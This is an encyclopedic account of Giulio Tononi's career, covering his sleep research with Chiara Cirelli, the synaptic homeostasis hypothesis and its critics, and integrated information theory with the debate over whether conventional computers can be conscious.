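# Giulio Tononi: career and work in sleep and consciousness science

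## Training in Pisa and work with Gerald Edelman, 1979–2000

Giulio Tononi (born in Trento, Italy, in 1960) is a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies sleep and consciousness. He developed integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of what consciousness is. He and the neuroscientist Chiara Cirelli proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that sleep weakens brain connections that learning has strengthened during the day. Tononi uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, which people have when awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep.

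### Education and posts

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Tononi began studying medicine in 1979 at the University of Pisa and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a selective school in the same city that offered two or three national places in medicine a year. Through both institutions, he earned an M.D. with honors in 1985 and a Ph.D. in neuroscience in 1989. Between the two degrees, he also completed a residency in psychiatry at Pisa, held a fellowship in sleep research at the University of Lyon (1987) and served as a medical officer at an Italian Army research center near Pisa (1988–1989). His M.D. was a general medical degree, though some short biographies call it a degree in psychiatry.

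In 1990 he joined The Neurosciences Institute, a private research center in New York under the biologist Gerald Edelman, and he moved with it to San Diego in 1993. He kept his ties to Pisa throughout, becoming assistant professor there in 1992 and associate professor at the medical school in 1998. His CV also lists a joint appointment at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego for 1999–2000. This may be why some reference entries place him at the University of California, San Diego, though his CV lists no post there.

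Tononi told Carl Zimmer, who profiled him for The New York Times (2010), that he became interested in consciousness as a teenager, through ethics. He had decided that personal responsibility depends on being conscious of one's own actions, so he would have to understand consciousness first. He approached the subject through psychiatry. An early encounter with a patient in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness, convinced him that the question was also practical, because science could not tell him whether such a patient felt pain.

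He gave this account decades later, when he already had a theory of his own, but his list of publications supports the early date. The oldest entry is his 187-page medical thesis of 1985, *Considerazioni critiche sul problema dei rapporti coscienza-cervello* ("Critical considerations on the problem of the relations between consciousness and the brain"). His 50-page thesis for his psychiatry specialization, four years later, deals with the chemistry of sleep.

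### Noradrenaline and REM sleep in the cat

Mammals have two main kinds of sleep. In NREM (non-rapid eye movement) sleep, electrical recordings of the brain show large, slow waves, which dominate the deepest stage. In REM sleep, the recordings look much like those of waking, the eyes move in rapid bursts, and the muscles go slack apart from twitches. People who wake from REM sleep often report vivid dreams. Tononi's early papers call NREM sleep "synchronized" and REM sleep "desynchronized".

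His first experiments examined how the brain enters REM sleep. The sleep researchers Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley had proposed that two groups of brainstem cells control this change. In their model, one group starts REM episodes, and the other inhibits the first during waking and NREM sleep by releasing the signaling chemical noradrenaline. When the noradrenaline cells stop firing, a REM episode can begin. If they were right, a drug that mimics noradrenaline at the right site should suppress REM sleep, and a drug that blocks noradrenaline there should increase it. Between 1988 and 1992, Tononi, Cirelli and their colleagues at Pisa tested this in cats, one type of noradrenaline receptor at a time.

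Cirelli, Tononi and colleagues (1992), in *Modulation of desynchronized sleep through microinjection of α1-adrenergic agonists and antagonists*, used methoxamine, a drug that activates α1-adrenergic receptors. They fitted ten cats with permanent electrodes and with fine guide tubes aimed at the dorsal pontine tegmentum, a small region of the brainstem. While each cat was awake, they injected 0.25 microliters of solution through the tubes on each side over one minute. They then recorded for four hours and scored each 30-second period as waking, NREM sleep or REM sleep.

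REM sleep fell from 15.3% of the recording time to 4.3%. The number of REM episodes fell from 9.0 to 4.0, and their length from 4.3 minutes to 2.6. NREM sleep hardly changed, at about 35%, and the cats spent the lost REM time awake. In one cat given three different doses, REM sleep fell from 18.1% of the session without the drug to 16.8%, 10.4% and 5.0% as the dose rose. The same injection a millimeter or two away had no effect, which makes a general effect on the animal unlikely.

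Prazosin, which blocks α1 receptors, cancelled the effect of methoxamine but produced no significant change in REM sleep by itself. So α1 receptors in this region can suppress REM sleep when a drug activates them, but the experiment leaves open whether the cat's own noradrenaline normally has much effect through them. The evidence for β receptors was better. Cirelli and colleagues recall that in their earlier work a β activator had reduced REM sleep and a β blocker, propranolol, had increased it, mainly by adding episodes. Clonidine, which activates α2 receptors, had suppressed it almost completely.

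Through the 1990s, Tononi and Cirelli went on to study which genes switch on during waking and sleep. Tononi worked separately on consciousness with Edelman.

### Edelman and reentry

Edelman, who had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on the structure of antibodies, applied an idea from immunology to the brain. The immune system makes a great variety of antibodies before any infection arrives, then multiplies the ones that fit. Edelman proposed a theory he called neural Darwinism, in which the developing brain likewise produces a great variety of neuronal groups, small clusters of strongly connected cells, and experience strengthens some at the expense of others.

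Edelman still had to explain how so many specialized groups of neurons produce a single scene. Some areas of the visual cortex respond mainly to shape, others to color or to motion, and there is no known master area where all the results come together. A person nonetheless sees one red ball rolling. Edelman's answer was reentry, which is continuous signaling in both directions between brain areas over many parallel fibers. Each area keeps altering the other's activity and neither controls the other, whereas feedback in an engineered device sends an error signal back along a fixed loop.

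Tononi worked on this with Edelman and Olaf Sporns, a computational neuroscientist at the institute. In 1992 the three published a computer simulation of the visual system. It had separate areas for different features of an object, two-way connections between them, and no area that received all the information. The simulated eye had to turn to one object, such as a red cross, when other objects shared its color or shape, so neither a color area nor a shape area could do the task alone. With the two-way connections in place, units that responded to the same object came to fire in step across the areas, and the eye turned to the right target. The eye did not turn to the right target without these connections. The simulation showed that reentry can bind features in a network designed for the purpose, but not that the cortex binds them this way.

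Synchronized firing could not fully explain consciousness either, and something besides unity had to matter. As Tononi told Zimmer, the brain's activity becomes more synchronized during an epileptic seizure, yet the patient loses consciousness.

### Neural complexity

By Tononi's account, he began in medical school to think of consciousness as a rich form of information in the sense defined by the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. Learning which of two equally likely states a photodiode is in, light or dark, provides one bit of information, while learning the state of a system with a trillion equally likely states provides about 40 bits.

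Shannon's entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain a system's state is. A unit that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and four such units have 4 bits together if they are independent. Shannon's mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the state of another. It equals the sum of the two parts' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. Two such units share 1 bit if their states always match and none if they are independent.

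Integration extends this to any number of parts. For a system X of n units,

I(X) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X),

the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. It is zero when all the units are independent and grows as they constrain one another. By itself it is no measure of what a conscious brain has, because it is highest when every unit does the same thing, as in a seizure.

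Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, therefore looked at how integration builds up with size. They wanted a number that is high when small groups of units are nearly independent, so that the parts are specialized, while large groups are strongly interdependent. They named it neural complexity. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, a later work on such measures, writes the formula out in a form equivalent to this:

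C(X) = Σₖ [ (k/n) · I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ ], for k = 1 to n.

Here ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ is the average integration over all subsets of k units. The first term, (k/n) · I(X), is what that average would be if integration grew linearly with subset size. Each bracket is the amount by which the actual average falls below this linear value, and neural complexity is the sum of these differences.

Four on-off units, each on half the time, are enough to show how it behaves. The last bracket, for k = 4, is always zero.

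| Four units | H(X) | I(X) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| All identical | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |
| Two separate copied pairs | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | about 1.67 bits |

In the third row, the first unit always matches the second and the third always matches the fourth, but the two pairs are independent of each other. For k = 2, the straight line gives half of 2 bits, or 1 bit. Of the six ways to choose two units, two give a matching pair (1 bit of integration) and four give unrelated units (0 bits), so the average is one third of a bit and the shortfall is two thirds of a bit.

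This row has the highest score of the three, even though it describes two separate systems. Neural complexity also equals half the sum, over k from 1 to n − 1, of the average mutual information between a subset of k units and all the rest. Cutting the four units between the two pairs gives 0 bits, which shows that the pairs are separate, but the formula averages that zero with cuts that go through both pairs and give 2 bits each. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the units form a single system. Connected systems can still score higher than separate ones. For example, if two units are independent, a third is on exactly when those two differ, and a fourth copies the first, every cut gives at least 1 bit and the complexity rises to about 1.83.

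The measure was more useful for networks that are already connected. In simulations of cortical areas, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman found high values with the wiring that real cortex has: dense connections, strong local links that form cells into groups, patchy links between the groups, and many connections that run both ways. Tononi and Sporns also searched for wiring that produces high values. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* describes how they began with random networks, rewired them slightly, kept the versions with higher neural complexity and repeated the process. The resulting networks were modular, with most links inside clusters, like the networks anatomists had mapped in cats and macaques. The same article adds that although modules account well for specialization, a purely modular network can integrate its information only by synchronizing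 as a whole, which is inefficient.

### Binocular rivalry and the dynamic core

None of this work had yet involved conscious people. Binocular rivalry offered a way to study them. When each eye is shown a different picture, a person sees one for a few seconds, then the other, and keeps alternating between them even though the pictures stay the same. Any brain activity that changes with the picture the person sees is a candidate for the neural correlate of that experience.

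In 1998 Tononi, Edelman, Ramesh Srinivasan and D. P. Russell showed volunteers two patterns, one to each eye, that flickered at different rates, and recorded the magnetic fields of the brain with sensors around the head. Each pattern produced a brain response at its own flicker rate, so the researchers could tell the two responses apart. The volunteers signaled which pattern they were seeing. The response to a pattern was stronger over much of the head, including the frontal areas, while the person was seeing it. In a further study, published in 1999, the four researchers compared signals from widely separated sensors. Signals at a pattern's flicker rate were more closely synchronized, both within each hemisphere and between the two, when the person was seeing that pattern.

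That is what one would expect if a conscious percept joins distant areas in one process, but it supports only half of the idea. Closer synchrony is evidence of integration, and the seizure had already shown that integration can occur during unconsciousness. The recordings did not measure how many different states the synchronized areas could enter. People also tend to attend to what they see and have to report it, and the brain activity involved in attention and reporting could also contribute to the synchrony.

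In *Consciousness and Complexity*, a 1998 article in *Science*, Tononi and Edelman proposed that the neurons underlying experience at any moment form a "dynamic core", a large group mostly in the cortex and the thalamus (a relay structure beneath it). In their account, these neurons interact far more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain over some hundreds of milliseconds, and their activity has high neural complexity. The core is dynamic because its membership changes, so a neuron can belong to it at one moment and leave a second later while still firing.

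The first of these conditions solves the problem in the four-unit example. To find groups that meet it, Tononi and his colleagues divided the integration within a group by the mutual information between the group and everything else. Each copied pair has 1 bit of integration and no mutual information with the other pair, so each counts as a separate cluster. Taken alone, each pair has a complexity of only 0.5 bits.

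Edelman and Tononi presented their full account to general readers in *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000). Cavanna and Nani (2014), in *Giulio Tononi*, sum up the collaboration as a theory of how the brain integrates enough information to become conscious. Its best result was an explanation of why consciousness can disappear while neurons remain active. In deep NREM sleep and in seizures, cells fire together in stereotyped patterns, so the brain has fewer different states available. *Consciousness and complexity: a consilience of evidence*, a later review that borrows the 1998 title, credits the two with recognizing that integration and differentiation have to be measured together. Measuring only the extent of synchrony would rate a seizure too highly, and varied signals alone could come from unconnected parts.

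The proposal left open how much complexity is enough and why a process of this kind should be accompanied by experience at all. It also had a technical weakness that later mattered a good deal to Tononi. Mutual information measures how strongly two parts vary together, whatever the reason. Two unconnected cells will share information if the same flashing lamp drives both, and the statistics alone cannot distinguish them from two cells that act on each other. Φ, the measure Tononi introduced after he left Edelman's institute, is based on how the parts of a system affect one another.

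## Sleep research with Chiara Cirelli, the Wisconsin posts and honors

Tononi's CV lists papers from 1991 on with Chiara Cirelli, who is now also a professor of psychiatry at Wisconsin. After the cat experiments in Pisa, their main question became what sleep does for the brain. *Disappearing Before Dawn*, Chi's magazine profile of their laboratory, describes their reasoning that if sleep meets a basic need of the brain, it should change the molecules in large regions such as the cortex, not only in the small areas that control sleep. Tononi told Chi that he was "romantically inclined" to believe sleep has a single core function.

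### Genes that neurons switch on during waking

In the mid-1990s Cirelli and Tononi found that in most of the brain, c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active, is more active late in the waking day than during sleep. In a 1996 paper in *Science*, they reported that the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that is the forebrain's main source of noradrenaline, controls this difference. In parts of the rat brain that had lost their noradrenaline supply, waking no longer raised c-fos activity.

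They then looked for other genes that follow the same pattern. According to Chi, in 2000 they screened about 10,000 gene transcripts in rats that had been awake, asleep for eight hours or deprived of sleep, and found 44 genes that were more active during waking or sleep deprivation. Many of these help change the strength of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Two of them, bdnf and arc, also depended on noradrenaline, according to *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012) by the neuroscientist Marcos Frank, who became a critic of the hypothesis that grew out of this work. Cirelli and Tononi proposed that the low level of noradrenaline in sleep lets neurons stay active without strengthening their connections.

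### Sleep in fruit flies

If sleep has a core function, simple animals should need it too. In 2000 Paul Shaw, Cirelli, Ralph Greenspan and Tononi reported in *Science* that fruit flies sleep. A sleeping fly looks much like one that is sitting still, so they tested whether its rest has the other features of mammalian sleep. A resting fly needs a stronger stimulus than an active one to respond. Stimulants, sedatives and age all change how much it rests. Some genes change their activity between sleep and waking in both rats and flies. Most importantly, a fly kept from resting makes up for it afterward, regardless of its internal clock, which suggests that it needs the rest and is not merely inactive.

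Tononi moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2001 as professor of psychiatry. He became Distinguished Professor of Consciousness Science in 2006 and took the David P. White Chair in Sleep Medicine in 2008. Since 2016 he has directed the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness and chaired a summer school on consciousness that meets every two years.

In Madison, he and Cirelli used flies to look for genes that control the amount of sleep. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a four-year search through 9,000 mutant lines. The Scientist's *Gene may regulate need for sleep* reports that 15 lines slept at least two standard deviations less than average, and that the researchers chose the shortest-sleeping line for further study. These flies, which they named minisleep, slept 4 to 5 hours a day, while Science News Explores' *Awake at Night* gives 9 to 15 hours as typical.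 The flies' legs shook as they recovered from anesthesia, which suggested a mutation in a gene called Shaker, since such mutations were known to cause this shaking. The flies had a single amino acid change in the protein that Shaker encodes, a channel that lets potassium out of neurons.

The paper, published in *Nature* in 2005, showed that a single mutation can cut a fly's sleep by about two thirds. It was less clear whether the lost sleep harmed the flies. They performed normally, even after 24 hours without sleep, but they died younger. A faulty potassium channel could shorten a fly's life in other ways, so the early deaths are weak evidence that short sleep is harmful.

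### The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis

Tononi and Cirelli first stated the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis (SHY) in 2003. *Time to Be SHY?* (Tononi and Cirelli, 2012) sets out the argument in steps.

1. Animals learn throughout the time they are awake. Neurons usually signal an important event by firing more, so other neurons will receive the signal only if the connections that carry it become stronger. Waking therefore strengthens synapses overall, even though some of them weaken.
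2. This cannot continue indefinitely. Stronger synapses use more energy, take up more space and need more cellular supplies. As more inputs become strong, a neuron also has more trouble telling important signals from unimportant ones, and less room remains for new learning.
3. The brain must therefore bring total synaptic strength back down.
4. Sleep is the best time to do this. A waking neuron receives mainly the inputs that the current situation provides. In sleep the brain is cut off from its surroundings, and spontaneous activity lets the neuron sample nearly all its inputs, so it can weaken them without favoring whatever happened last.

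Tononi and Cirelli call sleep "the price we pay for plasticity". They make two further claims about mammals and birds, whose NREM sleep has slow waves. These waves arise as cortical neurons switch together between firing and silence, about once a second. The first claim is that stronger synapses make more neurons switch in step, which produces larger waves. The second is that the waves themselves weaken synapses. If both are true, the process regulates itself, because the waves shrink as they weaken the synapses. In 2012 they acknowledged that the evidence for the second claim was limited and indirect.

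The main rival view is that sleep preserves memories by replaying them. Groups of neurons that fired together during learning fire together again in sleep, which strengthens their synapses further. Suppose learning has raised one synapse from a strength of 1.0 to 1.2 while its neighbors remain at 1.0. Replay could raise it to 1.5, making it 50% stronger than its neighbors. Leaving it at 1.2 and weakening the neighbors to 0.8 would give it the same 50% advantage but reduce total strength. Better memory the next morning is therefore consistent with both views, and only measurements of the synapses can distinguish them.

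SHY can also include replay. Nere, Hashmi and colleagues used computer simulations in *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* (2013) to explore the idea that reactivation during sleep protects the synapses involved while the rest weaken.

### Slow waves after learning and the size of synapses

If learning strengthens synapses and stronger synapses make larger slow waves, the waves should grow in the part of the brain involved in the learning. The Wisconsin group published a test of this in *Nature* in 2004. Volunteers moved a cursor to targets while the computer rotated its path slightly, so they had to adapt without noticing. A control task required the same movements without the rotation. The volunteers then slept wearing a cap with a dense array of electrodes. After the learning task, slow waves were larger over the region the task engaged than over neighboring regions, and the people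 with the largest local increase improved most on the task after sleep.

The result supports the link between learning and local slow waves, but it doesn't show what the waves do to synapses. Chi notes that researchers interpret the data in two very different ways. Supporters of replay can take the same waves as a sign that the trained region is strengthening its new connections.

Later, in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017), de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues used three-dimensional electron microscopy to measure 6,920 synapses directly in the motor and sensory cortex of mice. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches, and stronger synapses tend to have a larger area of contact between the spine and the incoming fiber. According to a 2020 review, *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake*,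 the mice were 30 days old and in three groups. One group had spent most of the previous six to eight hours asleep, a second had been awake of its own accord, and the researchers had kept a third awake.

The contact area was about 18% smaller in the mice that had slept than in those that had been awake, while the number of synapses did not differ significantly. The small and medium-sized synapses, about 80% of them, were smaller by an amount proportional to their size, but the largest were no smaller. This is roughly what selective weakening would produce if the largest synapses hold established memories, although microscopy cannot show what a synapse stores. The researchers had to kill the mice to examine the tissue, so they compared synapses from different animals rather than following the same synapses over time.

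### Frank's critique and the reply

Frank had published his critique five years earlier. He called SHY elegant and its supporting evidence impressive, but he doubted Tononi and Cirelli's interpretation of that evidence.

He objected first to the molecular evidence. Many of the genes that are more active during waking help weaken synapses as well as strengthen them. Gene activity changes similarly in the cerebellum across sleep and waking, yet learning there depends largely on weakening synapses. Some learning elsewhere, such as learning that a signal no longer predicts danger, also depends on weakening them.

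Frank also found no convincing mechanism. Neurons in culture strengthen all their synapses when their activity drops for a long time and weaken them when it rises. By that rule, the silent periods in NREM sleep should strengthen synapses. Electrical stimulation at the rhythm of slow waves weakens synapses in some experiments and strengthens them in others, and sleeping flies have no comparable slow waves.

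His most practical objection concerned brain temperature and the stress hormone corticosterone. In rodents both are higher during normal waking and lower during sleep, and both can change the strength of synapses. Movement alone warms a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and increases electrical responses there without any learning. Researchers usually rule out time of day by keeping some animals awake when they would normally sleep, but this also raises temperature and corticosterone. The objection also applies to the later electron-microscope study, since both of its waking groups would have had these increases.

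Frank's group had evidence against SHY from young cats. If a kitten has one eye covered during a critical period, its visual cortex responds less to that eye and more to the open one. Sleep consolidates both changes and further strengthens the response to the open eye, and there are chemical signs that synapses have strengthened. Cirelli told Chi that it was too early to call this a contradiction, because the cat results concerned local changes in a developing brain and SHY concerned overall changes in the adult brain. Frank answered that if so, the theory "can't be all encompassing".

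Tononi and Cirelli replied that Frank had confused the function of sleep with the mechanism that carries it out. Under SHY, sleep brings total synaptic strength back down, and they thought different species and brain regions might do this in different ways. Some synapses could strengthen during sleep as long as the total fell. They accepted that SHY would be wrong if total strength did not rise during waking and fall during sleep.

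Frank (2013), in *Why I Am Not SHY*, answered that function and mechanism cannot be separated in this way, because the theory is false if the process that weakens synapses does not depend on sleep. He cited a 2012 experiment by Sylvain Chauvette and colleagues in which slow waves strengthened synapses in living animals. He also asked why no one had run the obvious controls, such as cooling flies or holding corticosterone constant in rodents.

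Tononi and Cirelli are right that a function can be real before anyone knows its mechanism. But Frank's point about temperature and hormones doesn't depend on that dispute, and it calls for an experiment. Tononi and Cirelli's own test is also less strict than it looks, because they don't specify which synapses or how much of the brain they mean when they say total synaptic strength has to fall. A negative result in one region can therefore always count as a local exception.

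### Evidence since the critique

In *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* (Miyamoto, Marshall and colleagues, 2021), the Wisconsin laboratory followed AMPA receptors at the same synapses over two days. Most excitatory synapses receive their signal through these molecules, and synapses usually gain them when they strengthen. The researchers made the receptors fluorescent in 12 adult mice and tracked 1,530 spines through a window in the skull. They took images before and after a period of sleep, and again the next morning after the mice had learned to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Six mice then slept for most of the next six to seven hours while the other six stayed awake.

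The table shows how many spines changed, counting only those whose signal rose by more than 35% or fell by more than 26%.

| Period | Spines with more receptors | Spines with fewer receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep before training | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| Before training to just after it | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Sleep after training | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| Kept awake after training | 13.5% | 15.6% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Tononi's CV lists this paper under the title "Net increase", but the published title has "net decrease", which matches the results. The mice that had slept did better on the wheel the next day. The spines that had gained the most receptors during training kept an advantage after sleep because the others weakened, as in the example of the two routes to a 50% advantage.

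This is probably the laboratory's best evidence for SHY over replay, since it links the weakening of individual synapses to a learned skill. It also shows a pattern in adult mice that earlier studies of spine numbers had found only in young mice. But 12.3% of spines gained receptors during sleep after training, so replay could still strengthen some synapses. The mice that stayed awake may also have had higher temperatures and more stress hormone, as Frank had warned.

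Other laboratories have had mixed results. In *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, Cary and Turrigiano (2021) measured the small electrical currents that single synapses produce in the visual and prefrontal cortex of young rats. The currents were equally strong after periods of mostly sleep and mostly waking. Responses in the visual cortex of freely moving rats were also stable, even across long periods of natural sleep and waking. These measure synaptic strength more directly than synapse size does, and by Tononi and Cirelli's own test the result counts against SHY, at least for these regions and this age.

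In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* (2024), Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues repeatedly imaged every excitatory synapse on single neurons in zebrafish larvae. The neurons gained synapses during waking and lost them during sleep, as SHY predicts, but the effect varied by neuron type. Losses were greatest when the fish slept after a long time awake. This suggests that synaptic weakening depends on how much the animal needs sleep, and that sleep alone is not enough to cause it.

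In *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* (2020), Cirelli and Tononi reported that synapses were smaller after sleep on average, with differences between the cortex and the hippocampus. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, a July 2026 study, reports that the effects of sleep also vary with cortical region and the animal's age.

The first evidence from living human brains on a marker of synapse density came in June 2026. In *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A*, Elmenhorst, Foerges and colleagues (2026) scanned 40 volunteers twice. Half slept normally between the scans, and half had been awake for 28 hours by the second. SV2A is a protein in the small sacs that hold a neuron's chemical signals, and researchers use it to estimate the number of synapses. In the people who stayed awake, it increased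 significantly in six of eight brain regions, for example by 5.6% in the hippocampus. It did not change significantly in those who slept. People with a larger increase also had a larger rise in slow waves when they finally slept.

SV2A does not measure how strong synapses are, and the increase could reflect more of the protein in each synapse. The scans also tested only the rise that SHY predicts during waking, not the fall during sleep, because the second scan came before the recovery sleep.

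Frank had also asked why stronger synapses should make an animal sleepy. Elmenhorst and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers strengthened synapses in the prefrontal cortex of mice, and the mice then slept longer and more deeply. Iino and Shi (2025), in *Frontal synaptic plasticity*, discuss this work as evidence that synapses help build up the need for sleep. The experiment provides a causal test of the first part of SHY, which had lacked one in 2012.

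By 2026, researchers had found signs that synapses strengthen during waking and weaken during sleep in flies, fish and rodents. In people, they had found signs of the strengthening during waking. They had also found enough exceptions to make a uniform effect across the brain unlikely. *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, published in 2025, still calls the changes during sleep controversial and cites studies in which NREM sleep strengthens synapses. None of these experiments shows that restoring synaptic strength is the essential reason for sleep, since an animal could weaken its synapses during sleep and still need sleep mainly for something else.

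### Honors

Most of Tononi's early honors were for sleep research. His CV lists the Pfizer Award in Sleep Science (2003), the U.S. National Institutes of Health Director's Pioneer Award (2005) and the European Sleep Research Society's Pisa Sleep Award (2006). Harvard Medical School gave him the Peter C. Farrell Prize in Sleep Medicine in 2017 for lifetime contributions to the field, and he received the Bernese Sleep Award in 2018.

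According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Tononi received the Klaus Joachim Zülch Prize (2017) and the Leibniz Chair of the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg (2018) for his work on consciousness. His CV calls the Zülch Prize the International Prize for Translational Neuroscience.

Other honors include the John W. Severinghaus Award of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2011) and the Humboldt Research Award (2018). He holds honorary doctorates from the University of Zurich (2006) and the National University of San Martín in Argentina (2017).

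## Integrated information theory, its co-authors and the case against conscious computers

Tononi introduced Φ (phi) in papers published in 2003 and 2004 to address the weaknesses of neural complexity, a measure that could be high even for separate systems. Integrated information theory (IIT) also began with the 2004 paper.

### From neural complexity to Φ

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the early definition of Φ in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). The calculation divides a system into two parts, A and B, then holds B's units at their present states and sets A's units at random. Any variation in B's next state must come from A, so the entropy of that state, in bits, measures A's effect on B. The calculation is repeated with A and B swapped, and the two results are added. Φ is the total for the weakest cut, where the parts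 affect each other least. When comparing cuts, Tononi divided each total by the number of units in the smaller part, because otherwise the weakest cut would usually split off a single unit.

If every unit in the two copied pairs from the four-unit example copies its partner at each step, nothing done to one pair changes the other. The cut between the pairs therefore gives 0 bits, and the four units together have a Φ of zero. Each pair alone has a Φ of 2 bits, one in each direction, so the units form two small integrated systems instead of one large one. Two unconnected cells that respond to the same lamp also have a Φ of zero, because randomizing one doesn't change the other.

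### The theory in version 4.0

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start with experience before turning to the brain. They look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms, and translate each one into a requirement on a physical system's causal powers. Their example of an experience is that of a person who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

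| Property | In the example | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person who has it | The system's parts must affect one another |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system's current state must pick out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | The person does not see the left and right sides separately | The whole must have causal power that its parts lack when separated |
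| Exclusion | The scene includes the wall in front but not the wall behind | One definite set of units must have this power |
| Composition | The body is on the bed and the bed is in the room | Groups of units inside the system must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

To apply these requirements, researchers describe a system as a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and list how likely each next state is given each present one. For any group of units in its current state, they find the cause and the effect that the group specifies most strongly. They then cut the group in every possible way and record the smallest loss in how strongly it specifies that cause and effect. This number, written φs, now serves the purpose that Φ served in early versions of the theory. Among overlapping groups, they call the one with the highest φs a complex, and under IIT only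 that one is conscious.

Next they work out the causes and effects of every smaller group within the complex, and how these overlap. Together these form the complex's cause-effect structure, and Φ now means the sum of the φ values of everything in it. Albantakis and colleagues hold that an experience is identical to this structure. In their view, the structure's form accounts for what the experience is like, and Φ measures how much consciousness there is.

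The theory's best result of this kind concerns space. In a grid of connected units, each unbroken patch has its own causes and effects, and the patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in their visual field. Tononi and Andrew Haun proposed in 2019 that grid-like areas of cortex are why space feels extended. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues write in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that no other major theory of consciousness has an account of this. They consider the theory's exclusion axiom a reasonable assumption, but write that introspection does not make it obvious.

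A high Φ does not imply intelligence. Four logic gates can have a φs above zero, while a machine that outperforms people at every task might have almost none. Φ also differs from the amount of information in the everyday sense. IIT counts only what a system's present state specifies about its own past and future, not what a hard disk holds for the people who read it.

Having many connections is not enough either. A feed-forward network, where signals travel only one way, scores zero because later units never affect earlier ones. Tononi's favorite example from the brain is the cerebellum. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with the cortex's 16 billion, but its modules have few connections with one another, and people who lose it remain conscious.

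### Albantakis, Koch and other co-authors

Larissa Albantakis joined Tononi's laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher in 2012 and is the first author of version 4.0 of the theory. She had also worked on version 3.0, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014). Its first author, Masafumi Oizumi, also had a post at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan. The neurologist Melanie Boly co-wrote version 4.0. Erik Hoel worked with Albantakis and Tononi on whether a system can have more causal power when researchers describe it in larger units, such as neurons rather than molecules.

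Christof Koch was at first something of a rival to Tononi. In the 1990s he and Francis Crick were looking for the particular neurons whose activity accompanies consciousness, and a talk in November 2000 was titled "Tononi vs. Crick and Koch". Koch later became Tononi's co-author and the theory's best-known advocate. Aaronson called him "an evangelist for IIT" in 2014, and Koch's 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself* is subtitled *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*.

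Tononi is on the advisory board of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, which funds his consciousness research, according to the foundation's *Giulio Tononi, M.D., Ph.D*. Koch has served as the foundation's chief scientist.

### The argument about computers

Tononi and Koch use IIT to argue that conventional computers cannot be conscious in any significant way, however well they perform. They argue that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, which can differ between two machines that compute the same function. The hardware of a conventional computer breaks up into small units with little Φ, whatever program it runs. So even a perfect simulation of someone's brain would not have that person's experience.

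This conflicts with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) defends neither view outright, but it uses a well-known thought experiment against the claim that causal structure determines whether a system is conscious. Engineers replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond in the same way, until the whole brain runs on conventional computing hardware. The person still talks about colors and pains as before. Under IIT, they are no longer conscious, but nothing they say or do could reveal this.

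Tononi can accept this because, in his theory, talking about experience is a behavior that a system can produce without having any experience. But researchers rely on what people say about their experience when they test theories of consciousness, so his reply makes that evidence harder to interpret.

### Aaronson's objection and the conscious grid

Aaronson disputed the link between Φ and consciousness more directly. He described a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a certain matrix, a calculation related to the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. Every large set of outputs depends on every large set of inputs, so the system can't be divided into two weakly connected parts, and Φ comes to half the information in it. A system with about 10¹⁴ variables would have a higher Φ than any plausible figure for a human brain. He argued that networks known as expander graphs, in which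 each gate has only a few connections, would also have a very high Φ. None of these systems does anything that people would call intelligent.

Tononi answered in a 14-page essay, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider". Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* reports that Tononi accepted that a large expander network of XOR gates, a simple kind of logic gate, would be conscious. Tononi added that even a flat square grid of them would be conscious. Aaronson had not mentioned grids. He estimated that a grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a trillion gates would have a Φ of around a million. In a single row of gates, Φ stays tiny at any length.

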